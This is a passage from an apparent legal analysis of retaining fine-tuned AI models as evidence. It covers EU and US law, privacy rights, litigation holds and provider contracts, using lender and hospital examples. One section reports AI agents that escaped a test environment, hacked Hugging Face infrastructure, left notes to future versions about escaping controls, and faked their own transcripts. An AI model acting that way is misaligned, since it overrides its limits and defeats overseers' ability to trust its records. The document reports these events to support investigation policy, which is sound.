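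Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the system provider and companies that supply components of a high-risk system. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the system provider needs to comply with the Act. It could sensibly include a promise to keep fine-tuned models for, say, a year, but Article 25 doesn't require one.

A separate set of duties applies to companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when somebody who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

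C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

The lender falls far short of this. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed. If the lender trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each, for three epochs, D would be 7.5 million tokens and C about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. (LoRA needs somewhat less.) Meta trained its recent Llama models on about 15 trillion tokens. N is the same for both, so the lender would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, about 670,000 times as many as it used.

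For closed models such as GPT-4.1, the customer may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. The guidelines then use a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² otherwise. The lender's fine-tuning job uses roughly one ten-thousandth of even the lower figure.

So the lender would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, and the company that trained the original would have documented only the original. Nobody seems to be required to produce model-level documentation for the variant borrowers used. The test is weak because it measures how much computing a modification took, not how much the modification changed the model's behaviour, and even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment.

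Providers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's transparency chapter commits them to document each model and keep earlier versions of that documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. This commitment is clearer than the rule for high-risk systems, but it still covers only documents.

The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, sets two further retention periods. Companies keep their descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. An incident file should include a root cause analysis, which would be a good reason to keep the weights the analysis depends on. However,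 the code doesn't list the weights among the things to keep, and an ordinary customer's chatbot is very unlikely to cause the kind of incident the chapter covers.

### State laws and the missing duty to keep evidence

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. All three laws require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that they don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish frameworks describing their safety standards.

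Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, an incident report has to contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description, according to LawAI. The developer can amend the report later but does not have to. SB 53 does not let the state's emergency agency, Cal OES, demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. A developer could apparently file its report, delete the model and still comply with SB 53, though the prospect of a lawsuit should deter it from deleting the model.

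SB 53 contains one retention rule, which requires a developer that redacts parts of a published safety document to keep the full text for five years so that the state can check what was withheld from the public. The rule does not address evidence from incidents.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It did not require developers to keep the model itself after retiring it, though outsiders would need the model to repeat a test. The amended law follows California's much more closely and appears to have dropped the record-keeping rule.

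Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, according to LaRoche. An auditor could discover that a company has no procedure for preserving evidence, but is much less likely to find a customer's model that existed for only two months, unless the audit takes place while the model is running.

LaRoche's criticism therefore seems fair for California, where the text is clearest, and probably for the other two. But closing the gap would not have helped the lender's borrowers, because these laws cover much larger harms. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A fine-tuned variant of such a model might meet that definition, but misinforming borrowers would not count as a "critical safety incident". Three of the four categories of incident require physical harm or, for catastrophic risks, at least 50 deaths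 or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

California may soon revise its law. A state executive order calls for officials to recommend changes to the definition of a critical safety incident, and LawAI has proposed several other changes. It wants Cal OES to be able to compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems with help from outside experts. LawAI's proposal would also require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

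This would fix most of what LaRoche criticises. An expert can hardly examine a system that its developer has deleted, so a five-year preservation duty would be much more useful if it expressly included the weights. But the duty would still begin with an incident, so it would not protect a model that a customer had deleted before anyone complained.

### The Justice Department's question about reliable records

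A company that lawfully deletes its records may still have to explain that choice to prosecutors, who consider the quality of a company's compliance programme, among other things, when deciding whether to charge it. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for evaluating these programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (which the guidance calls "Super Intelligence", as a September executive order requires).

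Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved, and of what the AI system did. They should also consider whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

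The guidance uses the example of zero data retention, where the company running the model does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. It tells prosecutors to ask whether choosing this arrangement was reasonable given the risks, and whether the customer kept other evidence. The choice would be easy to justify for an assistant that drafts birthday messages, but much harder for a lender that used it for debt advice and kept no logs of its own.

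But *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the department as saying that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. Poor records would not prove a crime either. Robinson reports that prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient, but that this would not establish criminal intent under most laws. They may also credit a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct. It is still unclear how they will treat a company that deleted data to comply with privacy law.

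The guidance would not have required anyone to keep the lender's model. It might have encouraged the lender to keep better logs, but "a reliable account" of an AI's actions doesn't obviously include what caused them, which the weights help to establish. A company could satisfy prosecutors with complete conversations, dated system prompts and a record of each model version, and still delete every adapter. It could also choose zero data retention and still save the adapter, because that arrangement concerns prompts and outputs.

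Congress could impose a firmer duty, but the bills under discussion have mostly concerned catastrophic risks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an earlier version of the proposed FRONTIER Act, explains that the government's emergency powers and the standard auditors would certify against both depended on a risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A preservation clause tied to the same threshold would not cover the lender.

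### Legal holds

In the United States, the strongest existing duty to keep evidence comes from ordinary litigation. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. It then issues a legal hold, an instruction to suspend normal deletion. A letter from a borrower's lawyer would normally trigger this duty, as would a serious accident that was bound to lead to claims, but a general awareness that chatbots sometimes make mistakes would not.

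Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies only if a party should have preserved the evidence, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. Harsher penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the evidence was unfavourable, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party.

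The lender's position depends on what it knew when it deleted the model:

| What the lender knew on 1 May | Duty to preserve the model? | Likely result of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | No | No penalty |
| One borrower had asked about an unexpected fee | Probably not | Probably no penalty |
| A borrower's lawyer had threatened to sue over the assistant's advice | Yes | Measures to repair the harm to the borrower's case |
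| The same threat, and a manager ordered the deletion to hide the model | Yes | Possible presumption against the lender, or loss of the case |

The first row describes the lender. A hold in November would preserve its remaining documents and logs, but it could not restore a model deleted in May. The deletion did not violate Rule 37(e), so the borrowers could not ask the court to presume that the missing model was unfavorable to the lender. Federal law also makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun, but routine deletion lacks the necessary intent.

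These rules give companies a reason to delete early. A company that deletes old models every month, before complaints arrive, faces little risk under Rule 37(e), but if it keeps them for a year, it may have to hand them over. The Justice Department's guidance discourages early deletion by having prosecutors consider whether a company's retention choices were reasonable, but it matters only when they are considering a case.

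With hosted fine-tuning, the party that expects a lawsuit may not hold the evidence. A company outside the dispute generally has no duty to preserve anything until it receives a subpoena or agrees to help. If the lender were threatened with a lawsuit on 20 April, it would need to stop its own staff from deleting the model and ask the provider to suspend any automatic deletion. Courts can treat material as within a party's control if that party has a legal right to obtain it from someone else. But a customer that cannot download its weights may have only a right to use them, so a court might find it harder to decide what the lender controlled.

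The lender and the borrowers would probably also dispute whether retraining could replace a lost model. If the training file and settings survived, the lender would argue that a retrained copy was good enough, so Rule 37(e) did not apply. Unless the provider had prepared for exact retraining, the borrowers could answer that a retrained copy may have a different error rate, and they would have the better argument.

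A hold works much better when people learn of an incident quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 August, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the breach. They specifically wanted any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls.

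After that letter, OpenAI could hardly claim it did not expect legal action. The models and records were its own, and it had already disclosed the breach, so the attorneys general did not face the six-month delay or the split between customer and provider found in the lender's case.

The breach also shows why a preservation demand should cover models as well as logs. According to LawAI, some of the agents successfully faked their own transcripts. An investigator with only the transcripts might believe a false account. Having the weights too would let the investigator run the same models in a similar test and see whether they faked transcripts again. A demand for "every record" arguably includes the weights, but a lawyer who wants them would do better to name them, along with the system prompts and the serving software.

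Judges can also order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, as one did with OpenAI's chat logs in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*. Such an order applies only to data that exists when the judge signs it. If the lender's provider had been keeping deleted models for a year, the regulator could have used its first letter in November to have the copy preserved until the case ended.

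## Data protection law and the right to deletion

An archive of deleted models would have helped the lender's regulator, but in the European Union the provider might have broken the law by keeping one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies may hold personal data and what they may use it for, and it lets people ask for their data to be erased. The conflict is greatest for health data, which has extra protection, so a hospital is a harder case than a lender.

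Suppose a German hospital fine-tunes a model on 40,000 notes about 6,000 patients to draft discharge letters. The model goes live in January, and the hospital deletes it on 30 June. The provider keeps a forensic copy of the adapter for twelve months, as it does for every customer. On 10 September, a former patient treated there for depression asks for her data to be erased, including anything trained on her notes. On 20 October, a man's family complains that his discharge letter left out his penicillin allergy. The woman wants the copy destroyed, but the family may need it to find out why the allergy was omitted.

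### From processor to controller

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hospital is the controller for its discharge letters, and the provider is normally its processor. When the service ends, Article 28(3)(g) of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the processor to delete or return all the personal data, whichever the controller chooses, and to delete existing copies unless EU or member state law requires their storage. The United Kingdom's version, in *Chapter IV Controller and processor*, makes the same exception for "domestic law". A California law requiring retention would not qualify for the exception in either version.

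The main AI laws don't require providers to keep weights, and the EU AI Act's six-month minimum covers only logs, so the provider can't use that exception. A processor may also act only on the controller's documented instructions, and the hospital's instruction on 30 June was to delete. That instruction applies even if the provider argues that the service hasn't ended because the hospital still buys other things from it.

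A provider that keeps the copy for its own investigations is deciding what the data is for, which makes it a controller under Article 28(10). It needs its own legal basis, normally has to tell the patients what it holds, and must answer their requests itself. It may also have to check whether the hospital trained the model lawfully. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a company deploying somebody else's model containing personal data should assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, in more detail where the risks are higher. The same reasoning would probably apply to a company that archives such a model, but a provider with 100,000 customer models could hardly investigate where each customer got its training data.

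The provider avoids most of this if the hospital asks it to keep the copy. The hospital then remains the controller and needs the legal basis, while the provider stores the adapter as the hospital's processor for an agreed period. This is probably the easiest lawful arrangement, but the hospital could order deletion at any time, including the day the family complains. A court might hold that against the hospital.

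### Whether weights are personal data

The training file and the logs clearly contain personal data, but the adapter contains only numbers, so the GDPR may not cover it.

Researchers have repeatedly recovered training text from models. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues generated text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and checked 1,800 passages they suspected it had memorised. More than 600 matched the training data word for word, and one gave a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually printed other text, and they collected over 10,000 passages of training data for about $200. Models memorise more when text is repeated in training, and fine-tuning normally goes through the customer's file several times.

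Somebody who already has a patient's note, or can guess its wording, can also test whether a model trained on it. This is called membership inference. A simple version calculates

s(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

where p(x) is the probability that each model gives to the text x. Fine-tuning on hospital notes makes all hospital notes more probable, so the tester compares the result with scores for similar notes that the model never saw. If those average 40 and the woman's note scores 95 (both figures are invented), the model probably trained on it. For a general hospital this reveals little, but for a psychiatric clinic it comes close to revealing a diagnosis.

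The test needs the fine-tuned model and its base, which an investigator also needs for the comparison runs. Such tests are sometimes wrong. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper the EDPB cites, argued that these tests can't prove what a large model was trained on, because nobody can measure their false alarm rate without retraining the model. That objection is weaker for an adapter, which costs a few dollars to retrain.

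The EDPB concluded that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract a training subject's data directly from it, and the likelihood that somebody could obtain that data through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant". Regulators should consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, along with the cost, the available technology and the chance that outsiders gain access. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a person's voice, can't be anonymous.

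The hospital did not build its adapter for that purpose, but trained it on a small set of detailed notes. A regulator would probably treat the adapter as personal data unless the hospital had removed identifying details or limited memorisation. Restricting access to the copy makes extraction less likely, but the EDPB wants the evaluation to consider direct access to the model too, which investigators would have.

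One way to limit memorisation is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that, for any set S of possible adapters,

P(result in S, with her notes) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without them)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. At ε = 1, her notes can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, so somebody who examines the adapter learns little about her. (Practical versions allow a tiny chance of failure.) The noise makes the model less accurate, and the hospital would have to add it during training. A provider that added noise to the archived copy would be altering the evidence.

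Some regulators disagree with the EDPB. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores word fragments and mathematical relationships instead of information about individuals. On that view, storing a model does not process personal data, and nobody has a right to its erasure, though people can still complain about its output. Denmark's authority had said in 2023 that a model is normally not personal data in itself. If these regulators are right, the provider could keep the adapter but not the training file, and the woman would have no claim against the archive. The argument seems weak for a model that can recite a patient's note. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when its technical encoding hides the connection.

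Both positions remain arguable after later court decisions. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. If the hospital had replaced names with codes before uploading, the provider could argue that the adapter was anonymous in its hands. But medical notes often identify people in other ways, such as by a rare disease or an unusual accident. In two copyright cases decided in November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they could reproduce, while the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs.

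EU lawmakers are revising the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. In 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. But the Council, which represents member state governments, agreed in October 2026 on a position that would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

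### The provider's legal basis

If the adapter is personal data, the provider would most likely rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. The EDPB sets out three steps for assessing whether a provider can rely on this basis.

The provider must first identify an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and "real and present", not speculative. Wanting to keep every model in case something goes wrong is too vague. A much more precise purpose would be to investigate missing safety information in discharge letters by keeping the models that write them for twelve months. In a 2019 case about security cameras in a Romanian apartment block, the Court of Justice said that an interest must not be hypothetical, but did not require harm to have happened already. Burglars had struck that building before, though, so the provider would have a stronger case if it could point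 to earlier errors by medical models.

Next, the provider must show that the copy is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. A manifest is less intrusive but can't reproduce the model's behaviour, so the provider has a fair argument for keeping the adapter. The provider would struggle to justify also keeping the training file and every conversation.

The last step weighs the provider's interest against the patients' interests and rights. People's reasonable expectations matter, and these patients have never dealt with the provider and may not know it exists. Safeguards can help the provider's case, but the EDPB doesn't count measures the law already requires, which probably include basic encryption and access controls. A short fixed retention window and outside approval for every access would count for more.

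A provider that passed all three steps would still need a separate exception under Article 9, because the notes concern health. Legitimate interests are not one of those exceptions. Explicit consent is, but getting it from 6,000 patients is impractical, and any of them could withdraw it. Another exception covers the quality and safety of health care, but it applies only on the basis of EU or national law. That leaves the exception for legal claims, so a provider that doesn't expect a claim probably can't keep the hospital's adapter for its own purposes.

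Three general principles would also limit how the provider used an archive:

| Principle | What it would mean for the hospital's adapter |
|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | The hospital collected the notes for treatment, so the provider would have to show that an investigation archive is compatible with that. It could not use the copy to improve its products |
| Data minimisation | It should keep the adapter without the training file unless it can explain why investigators would need both |
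| Storage limitation | It must set an end date and then destroy the copy |

Lawmakers may make the first of these arguments easier. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Council's text would expressly let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation". A provider could argue that investigating failures is part of operating AI, but the hospital has stopped operating this model. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027.

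### One patient's request and 6,000 patients' data

Article 17 lets the woman demand erasure if the controller no longer needs her data, processed it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to continue after she objects. The controller normally has one month to respond. German law requires the hospital to keep her medical record for ten years after treatment, so her request to erase that record will fail. But the training file and the adapter are separate copies, made for a different purpose.

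When someone requests deletion, the provider can easily delete her notes from the training file, but her influence on the adapter is spread across its weights. Current methods for removing one person's influence are mostly approximate. Any removal would also change the adapter's hash, and the result would no longer be the model that wrote the discharge letters. In practice, the provider must either refuse her request or destroy the copy for everyone.

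If each patient has an independent probability q of making a successful request during the year, the probability that the copy survives is

(1 − q)⁶⁰⁰⁰

An archived model has about a 55% chance of surviving if one patient in 10,000 succeeds with a deletion request, and a 0.2% chance if one in 1,000 does. An archive of models trained on many people's data can therefore last only if the provider has a lawful reason to refuse most requests.

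Under Article 17, a controller may keep data that EU or national law obliges it to process, or data necessary to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The man's family could give the provider the second ground for keeping the copy by threatening to sue, but the family does not complain until 20 October. If the provider grants the woman's request within the usual month, it will have deleted the copy by 10 October.

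Article 18 provides for restriction, which falls between keeping data and erasing it. The controller stores the data but may otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest. Data held this way closely resembles a forensic copy. However, restriction is the patient's right, and the provider can't impose it on her if she is entitled to erasure.

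One patient could ask the provider to restrict the use of her data instead of deleting it if the processing was unlawful and she wanted to keep the evidence. Another patient could ask for restriction if the provider no longer needed his data but he needed it for a legal claim. Because both patients' notes shaped the same adapter, his request could conflict with hers, and the GDPR has no simple rule for deciding between them. If she objects to the processing, she can also demand restriction while the provider considers whether its reasons override hers, which might preserve the copy for a few weeks.

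France's regulator, CNIL, recommends a similar arrangement called intermediate archiving. When a company no longer uses data day to day but may need it in a dispute, it moves the data into separate storage that only a few people can open. The company still needs a valid reason to keep the data.

### When a possible claim is enough

In its 2018 guidelines on sending data outside the EU, the EDPB interpreted the same phrase about legal claims and said that the "mere possibility" of future proceedings was not enough. It later insisted, similarly, that interests must not be speculative. Both positions count against the argument providers will naturally make, that any deleted model might become evidence.

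One reasonable argument for keeping the models is that companies routinely keep contracts until the time limit for suing has passed. Regulators generally accept this, although most of those contracts never lead to a dispute. But a contract mainly concerns the people who signed it, while the hospital's adapter may hold data about thousands of people who will never sue. German patients usually have three years to bring a claim, counted from the end of the year in which they learn of the injury and who caused it. A provider that followed the same practice as for contracts would therefore keep every medical model for more than three years.

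A complaint, a reported error or a known fault in similar models would probably justify keeping this particular adapter, but the fact that hospitals sometimes make mistakes probably would not. A short retention window with a specific reason is much more likely to be justified for models trained on less sensitive data, where Article 9 doesn't apply.

### EU court rulings against keeping everyone's data

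A law requiring providers to keep every fine-tuned model would give them a legal basis for doing so, but the Court of Justice might strike it down. For more than a decade, the court has ruled on laws that made telecoms companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where.

| Ruling | What the law made companies keep | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Nearly everyone's phone and internet records, for 6 to 24 months | Court struck down the EU directive |
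| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Similar records under Swedish and British law | General retention unlawful, but targeted retention allowed against serious crime |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Similar records under French and Belgian law | General retention allowed for a limited time during a serious threat to national security |
| *SpaceNet* (2022) | German records, for 4 or 10 weeks | Still unlawful, despite the short periods |
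| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | Internet addresses, used against online piracy | Allowed if strict separation prevents detailed conclusions about people's private lives |

In its 2014 judgment, the court objected that the directive covered people with no link to serious crime and set no proper limits on access. A law covering every customer's model would also include people with no link to serious crime. It would be less intrusive in other respects, because an adapter doesn't record everyone's movements and contacts, and many contain hardly any personal data. Lawmakers could improve its chances of being upheld by limiting it to certain sectors and requiring independent approval for access. *SpaceNet* suggests that a short retention period alone would not be enough.

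The 2020 ruling also allowed authorities investigating serious crime to order companies to preserve records they already hold. A legal hold on a model works in much the same way.

These rulings limit what governments can require. A provider that keeps models voluntarily is instead subject to the GDPR, which the court interprets in light of the same rights to privacy and data protection. The court's closest decision on private retention concerns the German credit agency SCHUFA. When people were released from their remaining debts after insolvency, Germany's public insolvency register kept the notice for six months, but SCHUFA kept the information for three years. In December 2023 the court held that SCHUFA could not keep it for longer than the public register did. SCHUFA used this information in its daily business, so a provider that keeps models only in case it needs them later may find retention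 harder to justify.

### The order in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained models on the newspaper's articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other news publishers brought similar cases. ChatGPT's conversation logs could show how often it reproduced articles, but OpenAI removed conversations within 30 days of users deleting them.

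In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused such a broad order, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. The publishers tried again in May. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

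OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists who was affected:

| Deleted data kept | Not affected |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API customers without zero data retention | API customers using zero data retention |

OpenAI would therefore have kept patients' conversations from a hospital with an ordinary API account, unless the hospital had zero data retention, which would have left no conversations to keep. The order covered logs and did not mention the weights of customers' fine-tuned models. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could access it.

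OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and in June OpenAI (2025) also took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations, more than enough for a representative sample, and that the publishers had only speculated about the deleted ones. It said they had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also said that full compliance would take months of engineering and break its promises to users, who discussed illnesses, relationships and business secrets with ChatGPT. It added that the publishers had known about its deletion policy since 2024.

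Wang had already answered the point about sampling. In refusing to reconsider on 16 May, Wang (2025), in a second *Order*, repeated a hypothetical about a user who gets around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If such users delete more often than others, a sample of the surviving logs will mislead. Say that 1 in 100,000 surviving conversations reproduces an article, compared with 5 in 100,000 deleted ones, and that users delete a tenth of all conversations. The true rate is then

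0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 per 100,000

A sample of the surviving logs would show 1, which is 29% too low. Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), and he left the order in place.

The same bias could affect an archive of fine-tuned models if customers could opt out, because customers who suspect their model has caused harm have the most reason to do so. The argument was weaker for OpenAI's API because, as the company pointed out, API customers could not delete individual logs to hide evidence. Wang still kept the API logs under the order.

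OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified, wherever the users were.

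OpenAI had kept European users' data for months before the order exempted them. An American court order is not a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, so OpenAI would probably have needed the GDPR's exception for legal claims to justify keeping the data. On whether the order broke the GDPR, OpenAI said publicly only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

The two sides also fought over a sample of 20 million conversations from OpenAI's stored logs. In January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's order to hand it over, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but thought three safeguards protected them: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order controlling how the parties used the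 evidence. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted" their conversations to OpenAI. His reasoning would apply less well to the hospital's patients, who never submitted their notes to an AI company. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs and put off a decision on penalties, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

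In July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for penalties again. They alleged that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order and had to replace over a million conversations in the sample, about 5%, as a result. They want the court to tell the jury that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. OpenAI had earlier denied deleting anything in response to the lawsuit. *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Wang told the parties to propose a timetable for their arguments. The main dispute was still open in November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein would soon consider whether the training was fair use.

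The case makes an archive look riskier for a provider. OpenAI fought hard to keep the conversations private but still had to hand over millions of them. An archive of customers' models would attract similar demands, including from litigants unconnected to incident investigation.

### US privacy law and orders to destroy models

An American patient has less power to demand deletion than a German one. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets patients see and correct their records but gives them no general right to have those records erased. It does restrict the AI provider, which would be the hospital's "business associate". The hospital's contract with the provider must require the provider to return or destroy patient information when the contract ends, if feasible, and to keep no copies. The contract may let the provider use the information for its own legal responsibilities, which might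 cover keeping a copy to defend itself against a claim.

California's consumer privacy law gives consumers a right to deletion, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, but it exempts most patient information covered by HIPAA. For other customers' models, it is clearer than the GDPR about whether weights can contain personal information, because since January 2025 it has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it.

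The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy the models themselves when they were built on data the companies obtained or used unlawfully. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data collected from children without proper parental consent. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

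These orders stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. A forensic copy would undermine them, because somebody could restore the model from it. If a for-profit American clinic had fine-tuned a model on unlawfully obtained notes, an order like Rite Aid's would probably require the clinic to tell the provider to destroy its copy too. But the model might be the best evidence of what the clinic had done to its patients. EU regulators could create the same conflict, since the GDPR lets them order erasure.

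The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data, required the company to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, but allowed it to wait while a government agency requested them or a law or court order required their preservation. A provider could likewise keep the clinic's adapter until the investigation ends and then destroy it. It could probably keep the hash to recognize an identical copy if one turned up later.

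## Customer ownership, and who holds the copy and the keys

Even where privacy law lets a provider keep a copy, the customer may object. The lender's transcripts show how its staff negotiate with borrowers, including which concessions they offer and how soon. A competitor with the adapter and its base model could learn much of this by asking the model a few hundred borrowers' questions. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its memos has more to lose, because the memos contain clients' secrets that the firm has a duty to protect. Both customers gave the provider this material to get a working model, and would expect the provider to destroy it once they stopped using the model.

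### Ownership and confidentiality terms

Under Thinking Machines Lab's contract, customers keep all rights in their datasets. The company owns its base models but claims no ownership of the "incremental changes" customers make to them, a phrase that almost exactly describes a LoRA adapter. For open models from other companies, ownership depends on the model's licence. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, for example, makes customers the owners of their own modifications, as between them and Meta.

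For an archive, the confidentiality clause matters more than ownership, because it limits what the provider may do with files it already has. Thinking Machines Lab may not use a customer's confidential information for anything outside the agreement. If the customer asks in writing, the company must return or destroy all materials "containing or reflecting" that information, and certify any destruction. A provider could argue that an adapter trained on the lender's transcripts doesn't contain them, but it would struggle to argue that the adapter doesn't reflect them. The clause's exemption for routine backups wouldn't cover a copy saved on purpose.

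The lender could therefore end the archiving of its model by sending a letter. Clicking delete alone may not count as the written request that the clause requires.

An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* treats customers' inputs and outputs as confidential and commits OpenAI to deleting them within 30 days of the contract's end unless the law requires otherwise. It also lets OpenAI use this content to enforce its policies, which gives the company a somewhat better argument for keeping evidence about a customer who broke them. The definition of this content doesn't mention fine-tuned weights. On a separate privacy page, quoted by the website ConductAtlas, OpenAI tells customers that their fine-tuned models are "for your use alone". A customer could reasonably read that as ruling out an archive for investigators.

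Under the older OpenAI terms, a party that wants the other to cover the cost of a lawsuit must cooperate, which includes preserving relevant content. OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims excludes claims that result from the customer's fine-tuning or training data. A customer accused of infringement might therefore want a saved copy of its fine-tuned model, because comparing it with the base model could show that the base model produces the same text.

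Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* classify the materials a customer supplies for fine-tuning as customer content, which its *Commercial Terms* treat as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share that information with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it. An independent examiner might not count as any of these, so Anthropic would probably need the customer's consent or a legal demand before letting one test a saved model.

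A provider could avoid many of these limits by changing its contract. Thinking Machines Lab can update its standard terms at any time, and customers accept the new version by continuing to use the service. But a new clause would probably not apply to models that customers had already deleted, and large customers often negotiate their own agreements, which override the standard terms.

A manifest is much easier to keep than a copy of the model. Thinking Machines Lab owns the technical and usage data that its service collects, apart from customer content, and may use it for any lawful purpose. Dates, settings and model versions probably count as technical and usage data. It is less clear whether a hash of the training file does, because the provider computes it from customer content.

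None of this does much to help people harmed by a model. The Thinking Machines Lab contract has no intended third-party beneficiaries, so even if it promised to keep every model for a year, the borrowers probably couldn't sue to enforce that. Disputes between the company and its customers go to confidential arbitration, so the borrowers might never hear about them. The standard terms also bar customers from uploading health or financial information, so the lender's transcripts and the hospital's notes would probably both violate them.

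### Trade secrets in a supplier's hands

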